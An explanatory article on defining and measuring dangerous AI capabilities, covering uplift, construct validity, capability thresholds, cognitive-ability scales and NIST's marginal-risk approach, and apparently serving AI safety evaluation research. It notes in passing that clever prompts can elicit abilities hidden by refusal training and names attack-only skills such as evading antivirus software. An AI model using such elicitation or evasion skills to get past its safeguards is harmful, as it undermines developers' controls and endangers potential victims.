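# Harm-based and ability-based definitions of dangerous AI capability

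## What "dangerous capability" means and why its definition is disputed

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could contribute to severe harm. Developers of the most advanced models test for such capabilities before release, and many have promised extra safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. Researchers disagree about whether a dangerous capability is a single property, as a car's top speed is. "Offensive cyber capability", for example, might name one skill that a model has more or less of, or it might be a label for several unrelated skills, grouped together because each could lead to the same sort of damage.

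The phrase "dangerous capability" took on its policy meaning in 2023. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test what harm a model is capable of (dangerous capability evaluations) and, separately, whether it is inclined to do that harm (alignment evaluations). They were concerned with very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed defining the models that regulators should watch as those that could possess dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone had yet shown that they did. In October, the week before an international summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government used the phrase in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which described a practice in which firms state in advance the level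 of dangerous capabilities at which they would slow or pause their work.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation. The list mixes skills with outcomes. Long-horizon planning is a skill, as useful for harmless work as for sabotage. Weapons acquisition is an outcome, and a model could contribute to it by gaining access to an existing weapon, giving instructions or making a scientific discovery, which require very different skills. The list also omits browsing the internet and understanding text, although Shevlane and colleagues accepted that both could matter to an attack. Most entries were included because they are useful for exerting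 influence or threatening security, so the list is worded mostly in terms of abilities but selected mostly for harm. Shevlane and colleagues called it non-exhaustive, and they were arguing for testing rather than proposing a taxonomy. The same mixture persists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, which has a category defined by the potential for mass harm that ranges from weapons development to situational awareness.

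Most work on deliberate misuse concerns three categories. Offensive cyber capability covers finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in, steal or destroy. Biological and chemical capability, which policy documents often group with radiological and nuclear threats as "CBRN", covers help with making, obtaining or releasing agents that could cause mass casualties. Persuasion covers changing people's beliefs through communication, and is usually grouped with manipulation, which means changing beliefs or behaviour without the person's full awareness.

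### Skills and outcomes

An ability-based definition groups tasks by the underlying skill or knowledge they call on. For example, reading a menu, a tenancy agreement and an unfamiliar novel in French all count as one ability, because they call on the same knowledge of the language.

A harm-based definition groups tasks that contribute to the same kind of harm, whatever skills they need. For example, it would group picking a lock, climbing to an open window, and phoning a homeowner while pretending to be from the gas company to learn when the house will be empty, because all three can contribute to burglary. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes this approach. It considers a skill dangerous when the skill "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

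The fixed-model test distinguishes the two definitions by keeping the model the same and changing the world around it. Suppose every house in a town gets new locks. A burglar who could open the old locks still has that skill but can no longer use it to break into those houses. Similarly, software companies might repair every flaw of the type an AI model is good at finding, or firms selling synthetic DNA might start checking who orders what. The model's capability would then be unchanged under the ability-based definition but smaller under the harm-based one.

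Keeping the model fixed takes care, because a language model does nothing useful without other software. People run it through a scaffold of tools, prompts and surrounding software, and a better scaffold can turn failures into successes without changing the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat the rest as background conditions, like the lighting in a room during an eye test. They regard this choice as largely conventional. Scaffolding that never varies between evaluations might as well count as part of the model, and very elaborate scaffolding might create a new model. The fixed-model test works under either convention, as long as the scaffold stays fixed too.

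The wording of the task also matters. The glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) for the International AI Safety Report defines capabilities as tasks that a person or system can perform "in specific conditions". "Can find flaws in the current version of this web browser" sounds like a skill, but it may become false when the browser improves. Describing the kind of flaw and the difficulty of the code instead would avoid this problem. The fixed-model test gives a clear answer only when the description leaves out the part of the world that is about to change.

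The fixed-harm test instead keeps the harm the same and varies the skills that lead to it. An intruder can enter a company's network by exploiting a flaw in its software or by phishing, sending an employee a deceptive message that coaxes out a password. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats these as alternative ways through a single step of an attack, so success at either one gets the attacker in. A model that is good at phishing and a model that is good at finding flaws have some of the same capability under a harm-based definition, but different capabilities under an ability-based one, where phishing may well belong with persuasion.

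It is also just as common for one skill to serve opposite ends. The security writer Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that medical schools cannot teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison, and that reviewing code for weaknesses draws on the same knowledge as attacking it. Under an ability-based definition, each pair is a single capability, and nothing about the capability itself marks it as dangerous. Explaining why anyone tracks it requires some reference to harm, which the definition does not include.

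People on both sides can accept that harm is the reason for caring about these categories. They disagree about whether harm also sets the boundary of each category, or whether each one is based on something real that would be a coherent ability even if nobody had ever thought of misusing it. An intermediate view holds that a harm sets the boundary of the category and several distinct abilities together determine the level inside it.

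### The model and the person using it

Neither definition specifies whether the capability in question is the model's or its user's. Harding and Sharadin separate the claim that a model can do something from the claim that a user can do it with the model. For example, a model may be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create it with the model's help, perhaps because they can repair and join the pieces that the model gets nearly right. Conversely, a model may be able to explain why an experiment failed, but a novice may not think to ask or may be unable to carry out the answer. Harding and Sharadin's own account, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", covers only the claim about the model.

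The problem arose in computer security long before language models. Schneier recalls the "script kiddies", attackers with little knowledge who ran tools other people had written. He says such people have ability without skill, using "ability" to mean what a person can do with the tools available. That is close to the opposite of its meaning in "ability-based definition", where it means the underlying skill.

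Ability-based definitions can cover what people gain from a model, as when a tourist gets through a French contract with its help, with no apparent harm to anyone. Harm-based definitions can cover what a model does with hardly any user involvement, such as breaking into a network and wiping its data on its own.

For claims about users, the usual measure is uplift: the increase in what a given actor can achieve with a model, compared with the tools the actor already has. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that an uplift experiment compare people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition is there to catch cases in which the person merely passes on the model's answer. They then divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it:

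U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

In an invented example, novices succeed at a task 10% of the time unaided and 50% of the time with a model, so U is 5. Experts using the same model go from 80% to 90%, so their U is about 1.1. Uplift therefore depends on the user as well as the model. If unaided people never succeed, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. But the ratio can mislead, because it is also 5 when success rises from one in ten thousand to five in ten thousand. In a small trial, the unaided group may also score zero by chance, which makes the ratio infinite.

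Researchers who run experiments on "uplift" are dissatisfied with the term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use it with risk in mind, while researchers on human performance use it for any improvement. The paper avoids it as a main label for studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and finds that it becomes clearer once someone has described the actor, the actor's motives and the resources available. It also recommends measuring success at several points along a laboratory procedure rather than giving a single verdict on whether uplift occurred.

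A threat model sets out who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources and against what defences. A simple one might describe a small criminal gang that has money but no programmer and wants to lock a hospital's files for ransom, while the hospital keeps backups offline. An analyst can use the threat model to look for the bottleneck, the step that most limits the gang's chance of success. An AI model that codes well could make a large difference if the bottleneck is writing the software, but may make almost none if it is getting past the backups.

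Developers use tests and cut-offs to turn these definitions into decisions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the procedure. To judge a model's capability, the developer picks a set of tasks, called an evaluation battery, that it believes to be representative of potential misuse. It also defines capability thresholds, which are levels at which misuse could occur and further safeguards become necessary, and maps each one to a score on the battery. A low score then supports the argument that the model cannot do the damage and needs no special protection.

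*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes capability thresholds as levels of model performance at which new or more scalable hazards become feasible in the real world. This description combines the ability-based and harm-based definitions, because it refers both to the model's performance and to hazards whose feasibility also depends on other actors.

### When tests measure the same thing

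Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to release a pathogen, so test batteries consist largely of proxy tests, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. A proxy's quality depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity that cannot be measured directly, as a person's height can. Intelligence, depression and a model's capability are all constructs. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who says he can spot forged Ming vases. Testing him on Yuan vases alone provides evidence about his claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

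Psychologists have long checked constructs by comparing the results of different tests. Tests of the same thing should agree, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than with tests of other things, which is called discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a tool for measuring depression, which should not measure anxiety equally well. A questionnaire could agree closely with every other depression questionnaire and still lack discriminant validity, because all of them mostly measure general distress.

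These checks are hard to apply to AI. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmark designers often leave the concept they are testing vague, so two "reasoning" tests might disagree because one is bad or because they reflect different but defensible ideas of reasoning. Few benchmarks have passed any check of construct validity, so there is no trusted standard to compare a new one against. Agreement between tests can also mislead, since two multiple-choice tests may rank models similarly because both reward skill at multiple choice.

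When there are many tests, statisticians look for latent factors, which are unobserved variables inferred from how scores on several tests rise and fall together. Suppose a school records marks in French, German, algebra and geometry. Pupils who do well in French usually do well in German, and the same is true of algebra and geometry, but language marks are a poor guide to mathematics marks. Two latent factors would account for that pattern, and a teacher might call them "languages" and "mathematics". If all four marks rose and fell together, one factor would be enough. Statisticians couldn't tell from the marks alone whether that factor was cleverness, attendance or something else. Adding marks in music and woodwork might also change which factors they find.

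The same reasoning applies to AI models and benchmarks as to pupils and subjects. A single factor, called general capability, accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. This makes agreement between tests hard to interpret. Scores on a hacking test and a virology test may rise together simply because newer models are better at nearly everything.

Low agreement between tests is also hard to interpret because its significance depends on how offensive cyber is defined. People who consider it one ability should expect different cyber tests to rank models in much the same order, and should worry if they don't, but people who consider it a collection of routes to the same damage have no reason to expect this. For example, a burglar's skills at picking locks and persuading people by phone need not improve together for "can burgle a house" to be a useful description.

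The definition therefore determines which tests can substitute for others. If offensive cyber is defined as one ability, a developer can replace a full simulated break-in with a hacking puzzle that is easier to run, once someone has shown that results on the two track each other. The developer can then rely on the result until the model or its scaffold changes. If the category is defined by harm, every important route to the damage needs its own test, and a result can go out of date even when the model hasn't changed. As an example of a standard for proxies, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that they account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks outside the original data. That would still leave up to three-quarters unexplained, which is a lot when the result may decide whether a model goes on sale.

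The definition also determines when a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2025. They classed Google DeepMind's as a threshold on added expected harm and OpenAI's as a threshold on what the model can do, and concluded that the same model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's. They based this on the two documents and did not test a model against both thresholds. A model that automates break-ins at scale against firms that can restore everything within a day, for example, would plausibly meet OpenAI's description but fall short of Google DeepMind's.

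## The view that the categories name real abilities

The simplest defence of an ability-based definition is that "offensive cyber" names an ability in the same way "surgery" does. Surgery takes knowledge of anatomy, steady hands and the judgement to stop when an operation is going badly. Each of these has other uses, yet hardly anyone thinks "can perform surgery" is a vague label. Surgeons learn and use these parts together, and someone who is good at one operation will usually learn a related one faster than a beginner would. On this domain-skill version of the view, a category can have many ingredients and still be one ability, as long as getting better at part of it tends to improve the rest. Chess is a clearer example because its rules determine what counts as playing well, and chess programs have shown for decades that a machine can play well with almost no other skills.

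In the general-capability version of this view, the categories are parts of a single underlying ability. A model that reasons and plans better will be better at finding flaws in software, working out why an experiment failed and arguing a case. Danger therefore rises with general capability, and the category names only indicate where it will appear. The main evidence for this version is the general factor in benchmark scores. If this version were correct, setting limits would also be easier, because there would be only one scale to monitor.

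AI companies were discussing such a scale at the end of 2026. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity expresses a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called a week later for limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up. These proposals are mainly meant to keep AI under human control rather than to prevent misuse, but a single scale has the same appeal.

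Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

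A defender of the general-capability version can answer that loss is a poor gauge. The step from capability to danger is harder to defend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which concerns far larger harms than most misuse, notes that a model producing only text has fewer direct means of action than one connected to tools, and that a fairly limited system can matter a great deal if it is widely used or has a critical job. The general-capability version also treats cyber and biology as parts of the same capability, so something else has to separate them, and the obvious candidates are subject matter and harm.

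### When a model can do something

Both versions need an account of what it means for a model to have an ability. Harding and Sharadin adapt one from the old idea that a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. They start with a claim of the form "model M can do X" and make it testable in stages.

The evaluator first has to decide what counts as doing X, which Harding and Sharadin call choosing an operationalisation. An operationalisation consists of queries, which are occasions for doing X, and a success condition for each query. If X is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is giving the correct sum. The queries should resemble those the model will receive in use, a property called ecological validity.

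The evaluator next considers the background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and any tools. Kevin, the man who says he can spot forged Ming vases, does not lose that ability when the lights are too dim to use it. Similarly, a model that fails under one prompt may still have the ability, so the evaluator should look for any conditions under which it reliably succeeds. Success must be reliable because a program that printed random words would occasionally print the right answer.

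On a simple definition, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with something like this, but they reject it because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. Real tests have had the same problem. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on shortcuts such as the number of words the sentences shared. It did worse on examples researchers had designed so that those shortcuts would fail. GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

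They therefore add a condition about trying. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across queries when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.

Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do X, without implying that it has intentions. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding will change its answer to "what is 23 + 34?" when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

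On this view, refusals do not count as failures when measuring a dangerous capability. Suppose a model declines 95 of 100 requests to write an attack program and writes a working one in four of the other five cases. Its success rate is 4% over all requests but 80% when it tries. Five attempts are weak evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. Still, they argue that the usual training against harmful answers mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves the underlying ability in place, which is why a clever prompt can often elicit it. Even a perfect content filter would remove only what they call a deployment-specific ability, which is what the model can do in the form customers use. The generic ability would remain for anyone who ran the model without the filter.

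If training were so thorough that no prompt could ever get a model to try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Under the definition, it would then still have the ability, though most people would say the ability had gone. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible fix, requiring that some action the model might actually take would lead to X.

### From finding a flaw to carrying out an attack

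"Find a software flaw" fits this scheme well. The queries could be programs of a stated size and type, some with a known flaw and some without. The model succeeds if it names the flaw and supplies an input that triggers it. To check whether the model is trying to find the flaw, the evaluator repairs it, after which the model should stop reporting it. In a separate test, the evaluator renames the variables, which should not change the model's report. A model that still reports the flaw after the repair has probably recalled a published security notice. This procedure does not depend on who owns the software or whether anyone would suffer if it failed, so it supports the view that flaw-finding is an ability in its own right.

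"Carry out a cyberattack" is much harder to fit. The queries have to be targets, and whether the model succeeds depends on whether the target has installed its updates, whether anyone is watching the network, and whether the victim has backups. These facts cannot be treated as background conditions, because the definition requires success under only *some* set of conditions. Almost any model could surely break into some badly neglected network, and would then count as able to carry out an attack. The defences therefore have to be part of the queries, and ecological validity requires the sample of targets to resemble those attackers actually face. An ability defined by that sample fails the fixed-model test.

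Defenders of the domain-skill version can point out that the same is true of chess. Whether a player can beat a grandmaster depends on how good grandmasters are, so chess players are rated against one another. Evaluators could similarly build a fixed set of practice networks and say that a model can take over networks of that kind. This is a fair answer about measurement, and the result would be a real ability that passes the fixed-model test. But it would be the ability to take over those practice networks, and somebody would still have to work out how closely they resemble a hospital's network.

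The condition about trying raises a further difficulty. An attack differs from an authorised security test in that the owner has not agreed to it. Suppose an evaluator tells a model that the owner has agreed, and the model issues exactly the same commands as before. By the behavioural test, the model was aiming to get into the network, not to attack it in particular. On this analysis, the model has an ability to break into networks, and an attack is one use of that ability.

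How often a model must succeed before it "can" do something also depends partly on how much harm success would cause. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful capabilities, it may be worrying if the model succeeds in even one situation.

### Starting from cognitive abilities

If the familiar categories are awkward as abilities, an analyst could start with abilities that are more plausibly real and work towards the harms. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this approach. The analyst would list risks and 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities, then ask which risks each combination of capabilities might enable. According to the post, this leaves less room for confirming what the analyst already believes than working backwards from a known risk does. It could also give early warning, since a developer could watch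 for a worrying combination before any model was able to do the dangerous task itself.

By its own account, the post took 30 to 60 minutes to write, and the number of possible combinations of capabilities is a problem for its proposal. Fifteen capabilities have 32,767 combinations and fifty have more than a thousand trillion, even without allowing for different levels of each. The proposal also excludes knowledge on the grounds that knowledge alone cannot lead to risk. That may be true of a textbook on a shelf, but leaving knowledge out is strange when the worry about biology is partly that a model might supply knowledge its user lacks.

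A much more developed version comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They defined 18 scales in advance: 11 for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five for branches of knowledge, and two for other things that make a question hard, such as its length. A written guide for each scale describes tasks at each level from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of a five-person panel. They then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demand on every other scale is no higher.

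Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task needs 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Comparing abilities with demands explains the failure as well as predicting it. The ability scores also do not depend on which other models were in the study, unlike factors that statisticians extract from a whole population of models. Zhou and colleagues complain that safety evaluators use "capability" to mean performance on a particular set of tasks, and refer to levels that nobody has defined or put on a scale.

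*Nature* published a version of the work in April 2026, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* said the method could predict success on tasks a model "has never encountered before". The 2025 paper measured this with AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions from the scales averaged 0.84 on kinds of task already in the predictor's training data, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The closest rival method, a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question, also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the paper's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which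 was measured on familiar kinds of task and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

Prediction on unseen tasks is a real gain, but it gets weaker as the tasks become less familiar, and on new benchmarks it weakened most for the reasoning models, the type closest to today's. Dangerous tasks are likely to be unfamiliar in this sense. All the questions are text drawn from ordinary benchmarks, and none involves breaking into a network or planning experiments over several weeks. Biology shares a scale with physics and astronomy, and computer science shares one with mathematics, so a profile could not show whether a model's strength is in virology or astronomy. Only about 300 questions involve modelling other minds, which is probably the most relevant scale for persuasion.

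*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's secondary authors, suggests that the scales could add to safety testing by showing whether a cyber benchmark tests only knowledge or also the ability to plan and act on it. That would be very useful, but the scales for planning and execution are still only planned. The post recommends using the scales alongside tests of specific domains. Its author acknowledges assuming that a universal set of cognitive abilities exists and that researchers have mostly found it.

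Good predictions do not establish that the categories name real abilities. Zhou and colleagues got similar predictive power from 11 broader scales, and even from six of the original ones. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the scales, now writes that the initial choice of taxonomy is "not that relevant" as long as researchers build predictive models to check it. This is sensible advice for forecasting, but it is less helpful for finding out which abilities are real, because several different lists seem to forecast about equally well.

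One advantage of the abilities-first approach is that an evaluator can build a model's profile from harmless questions and rate how demanding a dangerous task is without anyone carrying it out. In principle, a developer could learn that a dangerous task was within a model's abilities without ever giving it that task. But someone has to describe the task before anyone can rate it, and that requires a threat model. The LessWrong proposal likewise starts with a list of risks. Working from abilities may reveal threats that nobody had thought of, but evaluators still need to think of threats themselves.

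*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) shows how easily harm-based categories reappear in lists of capabilities. For the paper, a team of experts linked lower-level capabilities and tendencies to the four large-scale risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Their list of lower-level capabilities includes "CBRN capabilities", which they treat as the main component of the corresponding risk, so the list partly explains a harm-based category by repeating it.

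### One skill for attackers and defenders

A long-standing objection to treating "offensive cyber" as an ability is that defenders have it too, as Schneier's example of code review suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes a risk as misuse when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, so misuse depends on the user's purpose. If "offensive" adds only a purpose, then "offensive cyber capability" means cyber capability plus a guess about the user's purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, comes close to this view when it lists "dual-use" cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among potentially dangerous capabilities.

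The objection is not much of a problem for the general-capability version, since on that version everything is dual-use. It is a bigger problem for the domain-skill version. The best reply is that the category includes some skills that hardly anyone but an attacker needs. Many people look for flaws in software for honest reasons, but far fewer have an honest reason to write a program that hides from antivirus software, or to copy files out of a company's network without setting off an alarm. A biological counterpart might be disguising an order for synthetic DNA so that the supplier's checks miss it. If skills like these form the core of the category, "offensive" describes the skill as well as the purpose.

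This reply is only partly convincing. Companies hire "red teams" to break in quietly and then explain how they did it, and people who design checks on DNA orders need to know how an order could slip past. Whether a skill is "mostly for attack" depends on how many people use it for each purpose. If every hospital started hiring red teams, hiding from antivirus software could become mainly defensive work, even if a model's ability to do it had not changed. The reply gives developers a reasonable way to decide which skills to restrict first, because restricting these would inconvenience few honest users, but it does not show that attack skills are a different kind of skill.

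A stronger reply would be based on whether the skills can be separated from related useful ones, rather than on who uses them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports some progress in reducing particular hazardous capabilities in a targeted way, but says that current methods of "unlearning", which try to make a model lose selected knowledge or skills, also sacrifice some beneficial uses. If a developer could remove a model's skill at hiding from antivirus software and leave the rest of its programming ability intact, that would be good evidence that the skill is a distinct ability. But a category made up only of skills like that would leave out finding flaws, writing working code and planning a long operation, which defenders use every day and a serious attacker can hardly do without.

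## The view that the categories are defined by the harms they enable

Under a harm-based definition, finding flaws, writing working code and planning a long operation all belong in "offensive cyber" because a serious attacker needs them, even though defenders need them too. People who hold this view think nobody could say what the category includes without some description of an attack.

Proponents of this view start from how little the skills within each category have in common. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for AI developers, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a single cyber operation may call for skills as different as writing a persuasive phishing email and knowing how networking protocols work. Someone who sorted tasks purely by skill would put the email with advertising and the protocols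 with network maintenance, and would have no reason to create a category called "offensive cyber". Similarly, NIST's list of barriers to a biological attack includes genome design and laboratory troubleshooting, but also money, staff and the checks that suppliers run on their customers. These belong on one list only because they all stand between the same attacker and the same outcome.

### Categories built for a goal

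In *Ad hoc categories*, the psychologist Barsalou (1983) contrasted categories like this with common ones such as "birds", which follow clusters of properties that occur together. An animal with feathers, for example, probably also flies and builds nests. "Things to take from one's home during a fire" follows no such cluster. Its members include children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket, yet the dog has far more in common with other mammals, most of which are not in the category. People group these things together because they want to get out while losing as little as possible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example, in which the one relevant feature that children, pets and heirlooms share during a fire is that they are invaluable.

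Categories made up this way have better and worse members, just as clearly as common categories do. Barsalou showed this by giving people sets of six items and asking them to pick out the members of ad hoc categories such as "things that could fall on your head", then rank all six by how well they fitted. This undercuts one argument for the ability-based view. Most people would probably agree that writing an attack program is a better example of offensive cyber than translating a ransom note, but that agreement is no evidence of a single underlying skill, because people also agree about which items best fit ad hoc categories.

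Barsalou also suggested that an ad hoc category might become as well established in memory as a common one if people used it often enough. "Offensive cyber" and "CBRN" have had years of use, which could make them feel more natural than they are. But Barsalou's experiments were about how people think, so they cannot establish which tasks share a skill. They show that a category can be orderly and useful even if its members share no skill, so the orderliness of the familiar categories is not evidence for either view.

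### Ladders and gates

In a guide for CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a path to harm. The skill is significantly dangerous if it widens the range of people who could do the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide. Being impressive does not by itself make a skill significantly dangerous.

Musheno explains the account with a metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and access. A state, a criminal gang and a lone novice each start with some rungs already in place. AI can add rungs, and the danger depends on how much of the climb is left afterwards. A model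 that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, so an ordinary person remains about as far from a nuclear weapon as before. A state with scientists and a civilian nuclear industry could get more out of the same explanation.

Musheno also gives a biological example. King and colleagues (2026) used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and found 16 that worked. The project required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. Musheno concludes that the project provides little evidence about what a malicious novice could soon do, though a well-equipped laboratory might benefit from similar tools.

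The ladder is slightly misleading because it suggests that all rungs matter about equally. In many attacks, every step has to succeed. Suppose an actor must complete four steps, with a 90% chance of success at three of them and a 10% chance at the fourth, which is laboratory work. If the steps are independent, the actor has about a 7% chance of completing all four. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain increases that overall chance to 8%, while a model that raises the chance of success at laboratory work to 50% increases it to 36%. The second model is much more dangerous in this actor's hands, even if the first did better on every written test.

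Musheno therefore wants evaluations to report six things. For the gang that hopes to lock a hospital's files for ransom, they might look like this, with invented details:

1. The harm, and the point at which it counts as done: the hospital cannot read its patient records for a week.
2. The actor, and what the actor already has: a small gang with money but no programmer.
3. The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens: writing the software.
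4. The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise: the gang no longer needs to hire a specialist.
5. The human work and physical constraints that remain: somebody still has to deal with the offline backups.
6. Whether the same capability could help the defence: the hospital could use the model to find its own flaws first.

An ordinary benchmark score would help with the third and fourth items but contribute almost nothing to the rest. The sixth item can matter a lot. Musheno reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes.

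This framework comes from a short introductory guide, and its usefulness depends on people filling it in the same way. Two analysts could easily disagree about how many rungs the gang has. Musheno responds that government agencies, national laboratories and outside experts should write testing protocols for each type of actor, which leaves most of the hard work to them.

### Marginal risk

Comparing an actor's prospects with and without a model gives the model's marginal risk, which NIST defines as the additional or novel misuse risk it introduces. In its comments on the first draft of NIST's guidelines, the AI Alliance, an industry group, urged NIST to use this standard, citing a US government report on models with widely available weights. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST's announcement of the second draft, lists greater emphasis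 on marginal risk among the main changes.

NIST argues that misuse risk is "not a function of the model alone". Harm usually follows a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Attackers may already have tools that suit them better, and controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a model can do. NIST therefore asks developers to draw up threat profiles, its term for threat models, and to estimate for each one how likely and how severe the harm would be, compared with what the attacker could do using existing tools.

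For cyber, NIST suggests three ways in which a model could add to existing harm. It could let each attacker attempt more attacks, make each attack more likely to succeed, or bring in new attackers. Its worked example concerns the first. Suppose a task takes up 20% of the time an attack requires, and a model automates it. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so in the same period an attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The marginal risk is the extra quarter:

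marginal risk = 1.25 × baseline − baseline = 0.25 × baseline

If that type of crime costs victims $1 billion a year, the model adds $250 million. NIST warns that the true figure could be lower, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or higher, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals. Either way, the estimate depends on the crime's existing cost, so if better defences halved that cost, the same model would add half as much.

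NIST tells developers to count existing AI models among the tools that attackers already have, so a model's marginal risk depends on what was released before it. Suppose two companies release equally capable models a month apart. The first might add a great deal of risk and the second almost none, because by then attackers can use the first. That makes sense as a measure of the difference the second release makes, but not as a measure of what the second model can do. A whole industry could also become steadily more dangerous while each company correctly reported that its own release added little risk. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the baseline, for example at what people could do with a search engine and no AI model, but then they are no longer measuring the marginal risk of a particular release.

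### When the world changes and the model does not

The two identical models differ only in their surroundings, and philosophers have argued about whether a capability can depend on those. They use the term "dispositions" for properties like fragility, which concern what a thing would do in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability" and "capability" among the words philosophers have used for these properties. Many philosophers hold that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on the thing itself, so two exact duplicates must have the same dispositions.

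Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. A key has the power to open a particular front door, but it loses that power if the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Weight is another of McKitrick's examples, since an astronaut with the same body weighs less on the Moon.

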